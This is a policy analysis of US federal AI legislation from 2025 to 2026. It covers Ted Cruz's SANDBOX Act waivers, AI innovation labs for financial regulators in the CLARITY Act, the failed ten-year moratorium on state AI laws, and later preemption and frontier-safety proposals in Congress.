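Parts of Cruz's text also appear to be left over from a different bill. It directs agency heads to consider the recommendations of "the advisory board of the applicable agency", although an earlier paragraph makes such boards optional. Section 703 refers to a programme established under "section 5107(b)", but the programme is in section 702. The Libertas Institute, a Utah think tank, has described a general federal sandbox bill, apparently Lee's, that would require every agency to set up a board of ten private-sector members. Half would represent small businesses, and seats would be split equally between the two parties. Most likely, Cruz's drafters adapted a general sandbox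 bill to AI.

That supports the Trojan horse charge, as does a comparison of the two bills' safeguards. Lee's bill is broader than Cruz's, yet it is stricter about consumer benefits, revocation and renewals. If the drafters were mainly concerned about the dangers of AI, one would expect the AI bill to be stricter.

Still, the charge fits section 703 much better than the waivers. A waiver would require some use of AI, whereas section 703's special message could list rules unrelated to AI. Even for section 703, "unprecedented" is too strong, because Congress can already repeal any rule with an ordinary bill, and the section would mainly get its proposals to the floor faster. The Trojan horse comparison is also inexact, because Cruz's allies openly advertise the prospect of permanent repeal.

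### A narrower scheme for banks

In 2026, a different AI waiver plan got further than Cruz's. Senator Mike Rounds and Representative French Hill, both Republicans, had proposed "AI innovation labs" at the federal financial regulators. Rounds described a "controlled environment" for testing new products. His co-sponsors included a Democrat, Martin Heinrich, according to Ripon Advance's *Hill, Steil, Rounds propose bill to unleash AI innovation*. The House Financial Services Committee passed its version on 24 June, according to *Sandbox or Quicksand* (Woodall, 2026), a critical report for Americans for Financial Reform. In July, Senate Republicans added the labs to the CLARITY Act, a large cryptocurrency bill, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026).

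Under the U.S. Senate's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* (2026), six agencies, including the Federal Reserve and the CFPB, would each run a lab. A firm they regulate could ask for relief from a regulation if its product made "substantial use" of AI. The firm would have to propose another way of complying and explain how it would manage the risks. A bank that wanted relief from one of the CFPB's rules would need approval from both the CFPB and its own regulator. The White House could not overrule either agency, and the bill would not create a fast track for repealing rules.

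In other ways the labs would be looser than Cruz's sandbox. An agency would have to approve an application that was "more likely than not" to meet the requirements. If the agency had not decided after 120 days and a 120-day extension, the application would take effect automatically, whereas Cruz's bill would leave the next step to the Director. The agencies' annual reports, unlike the Director's under Cruz's bill, could not name the participating firms. Woodall also objected that firms would not have to tell customers that they use AI or let them opt out.

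The same bill contained a second sandbox, run by the securities and commodities regulators, with much firmer limits. It would admit only firms with at most 25 employees and $10 million in annual revenue, and each regulator could approve no more than 20 projects a year. The Consumer Federation of America complained in its *CFA Letter to Congress Opposing “AI Sandbox” Provision in CLARITY Act* (2026) that firms could seek exemptions "merely by averring" that they were small and innovative, but this overlooks the size limits and the need for approval.

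Americans for Financial Reform (2026) and 77 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders on 31 July to oppose the labs. They accepted that AI could cut costs and detect fraud, but argued that banks were already using it within existing law. They also warned of "full waivers" of civil rights and consumer protection laws. This overstates the Senate text, which would waive regulations, not statutes. Woodall's claim that regulators could not impose the limits they needed also seems to conflict with the text, which lets them add "any additional limitations or conditions". They could still act against fraud, market manipulation and unsafe banking practices.

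The ACLU (2026) warned on 15 September that lenders might use the labs to avoid giving notice of adverse decisions. The statutory duty to give notice would remain, as it would under Cruz's bill. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI* (2026) announced another joint letter the same day, hours before a procedural vote on the bill.

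A motion to take up the CLARITY Act failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 50, when it needed 60 to pass. Every Democrat and four Republicans opposed it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). Senators never voted on the labs separately, and the dispute was mostly about cryptocurrency, so the result is weak evidence of what they think about AI waivers. EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) reported on 22 October that the bill was still pending.

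## The five-pillar framework and state AI laws

A company with a federal waiver under the SANDBOX Act would still have to obey state law. Ted Cruz also wants Congress to limit state AI laws, but he proposed that in his framework, not in the Act.

### What Cruz asked Congress to do

The SANDBOX Act belongs to the first pillar, on innovation and growth. Under the same pillar, Cruz wants faster permits for AI infrastructure such as data centres and power plants. According to Erwin's summary, he would also open federal data to companies training AI models.

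The second pillar concerns free speech and targets, among other things, "jawboning", in which officials informally press a company to take down lawful speech. Under the fourth, Congress would act against AI-enabled impersonation scams, particularly those aimed at older people, and extend the principles of the Take It Down Act to protect schoolchildren. Kraus found the proposal for schoolchildren unclear, because the Act already protects children from sexually explicit deepfakes. The fifth pillar calls for more attention to bioethics in federal policy and for opposition to "AI-Driven Eugenics". Kraus thought this pillar somewhat ambiguous too.

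The fifth pillar led to a bill that Cruz introduced in July 2026 with Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat. Cruz had not found a Democratic partner for the SANDBOX Act. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Warnock Introduce Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act* describes a commission that would hold hearings and advise Congress on the ethics of new technologies. The commission would have no regulatory power.

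Most of the argument has been over the third pillar, which aims to prevent a "patchwork" of regulation. Nextgov's *Cruz unveils new AI framework as blueprint for future legislation* (2025) lists the pillar's main request as clarifying federal standards to prevent burdensome state AI regulations. Cruz did not define "burdensome" or describe the federal standards. Congress could replace state laws with federal ones of similar strength, or it could remove them without replacing them, as Cruz had tried to do earlier that summer.

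### The moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. It would have barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. The bill spared general laws that treated AI like comparable technology, so an article for Lawfare slightly overstated its reach in objecting that states could not regulate AI "in any way". The moratorium would still have stopped most laws written specifically for AI, and the House offered no federal standard to replace them.

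Senate Republicans were using a budget procedure that lets a bill pass with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Every provision in such a bill must directly affect the budget, and a plain ban on state laws probably did not. So Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. The Texas Tribune reported that states would have to refrain from regulating AI for ten years to get money from a $500 million AI infrastructure fund.

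Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, argued that a loophole in the text also put all $42 billion of federal broadband funding at risk. If she was right, states would have had much less choice. Divided equally among 50 states, the smaller fund comes to $10 million each, which a large state could afford to refuse, while the larger one comes to $840 million each.

The Texas Tribune counted four Republican senators among the moratorium's strongest opponents: Rand Paul, Josh Hawley, Ron Johnson and Marsha Blackburn. Blackburn wanted to protect a law in her home state, Tennessee, that restricts AI imitations of musicians' voices. On 29 June she and Cruz announced a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. The exemption applied only if those laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden"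 on AI, which would have given companies an argument against almost any of them. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day.

On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. Cruz voted to remove his own provision. The result therefore exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption in principle, since its supporters had no reason to stand by a measure that was about to lose. But Cruz would hardly have abandoned it if he had enough votes to keep it.

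### What the bill and the framework would do to state law

The U.S. Senate's text of Cruz's SANDBOX Act contains no clause displacing state law, so the AI Now Institute's *Reject Federal Sandbox and Civil Immunity Bills* is wrong to include it among bills that "function as a moratorium" by blocking state AI laws. The text directs OSTP to coordinate with state sandboxes and accept joint applications, which would be unnecessary if a federal waiver already removed the state's rules.

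Courts sometimes invalidate a state law because it obstructs the purpose of a federal one, even if Congress never mentioned state law. A company with a waiver could argue that a state was frustrating the federal experiment by imposing the same duty that the waiver had lifted. It would probably lose because, under the bill, nothing in the programme shall "affect any other provision of law" outside the waiver.

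Kraus wrote only that the framework's third pillar "likely" refers to preemption, but Cruz's own statements leave little doubt. In his opening statement at the September 2025 hearing, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, he named "often-conflicting state AI regulations" among the things Congress should prevent. In *Will AI's Future Be American?*, an article carried by The Highland County Press, he also praised the White House's AI Action Plan, including its call to deny federal money to states with "unduly restrictive" rules. He had also used federal money to put pressure on states in the moratorium. Erwin, who supports the framework, called preemption its most critical priority.

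If Congress passed both the bill and a broad preemption law, a company could avoid both a federal rule and the state law that might have filled the gap. Suppose a lender has a waiver from Regulation B, and Congress has preempted a state AI law that required lenders to explain automated refusals. A rejected applicant would get a less useful letter, but she would still have her statutory right to specific reasons. State laws against deception would probably still apply too, unless Congress wrote the preemption clause very broadly.

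The gap could be wider for a driverless lorry. A waiver might lift the federal rule on warning triangles, and preemption might remove a state law requiring a human safety driver in the cab. Ordinary traffic law would still apply, and anyone the lorry injured could sue for negligence. But a negligence claim comes after the crash that the two missing rules were meant to prevent. Critics therefore have a point about products whose safety depends mainly on agency rules and AI-specific state laws, particularly where money cannot repair the harm.

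All of this depends on how Congress words the preemption. If Congress preempted only state laws on how companies build AI models, both laws in these examples would survive, because they govern how companies use AI.

### One national rule or fifty state ones

In *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, the Senate Commerce Committee argued that the moratorium would spare developers and small businesses "inconsistent and conflicting state-level laws." A large company can hire lawyers for every state, but a start-up may stay out of some states. Supporters also invoked China. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, a group aligned with the technology industry, told The Texas Tribune that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down."

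The argument is strongest for the models themselves. A developer usually trains one model and sells it nationwide, so it cannot easily follow one state's rules on training and ignore another's. A single large state could in effect set the rules for everyone. The argument is weaker for uses of AI such as lending, insurance and medicine, where companies already deal with laws that differ between states.

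Opponents of preemption reply that Congress is too slow to be the only legislature regulating AI. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, expected new problems to emerge over the next ten years and wanted states to be able to respond. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued that if the moratorium bars states from acting and the federal government does nothing, lawmakers have in effect decided to put innovation above everything else.

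Many conservatives opposed it as well, including some in Texas, where Republicans had helped write the laws Cruz was asking his own state to give up. Brendan Steinhauser argued in American Thinker that states should create their own sandboxes, as Texas had done. He noted that leading Texas state senators had written to Cruz and his fellow Texas senator, John Cornyn, to oppose preemption. Angela Paxton, a Texas Republican, called the moratorium "federal overreach" and said it would stop the state from enforcing protections against AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

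Other conservatives would accept some preemption. Daniel Cochrane of the conservative Heritage Foundation argued on Fox News's website that states must stay free to act while there is no comprehensive federal law. But he favoured narrow limits on bills modelled on those of California and Colorado, which he thought would impose "doomer AI standards" on everyone else. His approach would address the worry about one large state without stopping the other 49 from legislating, but Congress would have to decide which state laws count as high-risk, and the two parties would disagree about that.

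The Lawfare article also argued that the moratorium probably conflicted with the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government. That seems overstated. Congress may displace state regulation of interstate commerce, as it did for air fares in 1978, when it also ended most federal control of them. But the Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that Congress may not simply forbid state legislatures to pass laws. A preemption law would be legally safer if Congress wrote it as a protection for companies rather than an order to the states.

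### Later attempts at preemption

Republicans tried again in late 2025 but failed to put preemption into the annual defence bill. In December President Trump issued an executive order instead. According to Kraus, it directed agencies to curb state AI laws that "threaten to stymie innovation". Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, adds that it told the Justice Department to sue states over their laws. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so these lawsuits would need another legal ground, and the administration still needed Congress to enact preemption.

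On 20 March 2026, the White House sent Congress four pages of recommendations. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* considered them short on detail. But the White House clearly asked Congress to set a "minimally burdensome national standard" and preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens".

The most detailed attempt came from the House. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use. The preemption would expire after three years. In return, the largest developers would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, and could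 owe up to $1 million a day for violations.

The draft answered two objections to the 2025 moratorium by offering federal duties in exchange and leaving states free to regulate uses. According to a document from Trahan's office, the draft would preempt a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. It would also "federalize" the state safety laws for advanced models in California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call noted that the text did not distinguish federalizing from preemption.

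House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it turned a floor of state protection into "a federal ceiling". Steinhauser liked its focus on catastrophic risk but opposed the preemption. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal safety framework for advanced AI yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance. The draft was much narrower than Cruz's moratorium, but it still did not satisfy people who wanted federal safety rules.

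Cruz also worked with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a separate Senate proposal that was far from "light-touch". Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and that the government could block the release of certain models. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Cruz said the work concerned catastrophic biological and nuclear threats. He was apparently willing to accept considerable federal power over the most advanced models, at least as part of a deal that included preemption.

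The bargain did not hold. Gold (2026) reported on 10 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that senators might introduce a bill the following week. By then Cantwell had publicly raised concerns, and the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. The talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cantwell released her own framework in October, with a federal role in testing.

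Cruz blocked other senators' AI bills in September, including one that would have created an AI Safety Board. On September 30, he blocked Blackburn's bill to let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which described a long-running rift between them over AI regulation.

By December 2026 the leading proposals in Congress no longer called for overriding stronger state laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. An earlier draft from Trahan would have preempted state safety laws.

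### What became of the SANDBOX Act

S. 2750 appears never to have had a markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on whether to send it to the full chamber. By June 2026 the U.S. Senate had recorded only two actions on it, both on 10 September 2025, when Cruz introduced the bill and the Senate referred it to his committee. Cruz scheduled a committee markup before the August recess but cancelled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation.

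Cruz did not bring his own bill to a vote in a committee he chaired, which suggests that he lacked support for it or had decided that other legislation mattered more.

Cruz is about to lose the chairmanship. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, and the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026). Bills that have not passed by then lapse. The majority party chooses committee chairs and usually gives most weight to seniority, as Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate* explains, so Cantwell is the obvious candidate to replace him. At the September 2025 hearing, she was wary of an "AI Czar" granting exemptions.

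Cruz will still be a senator and can introduce the bill again, but a Democratic chair would decide whether it got a hearing. Rijo expects the result to keep Republicans from securing preemption for at least two years. Democrats will also be constrained, because Trump keeps his veto and most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate.

State laws will probably multiply in the meantime. Bracy (2026) reported in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* that Democrats had also gained governorships and state legislative chambers, and that several Republican-controlled states had passed AI laws in the previous two years. Each new state law would make a federal waiver, if Congress ever created one, slightly less useful to the company holding it.
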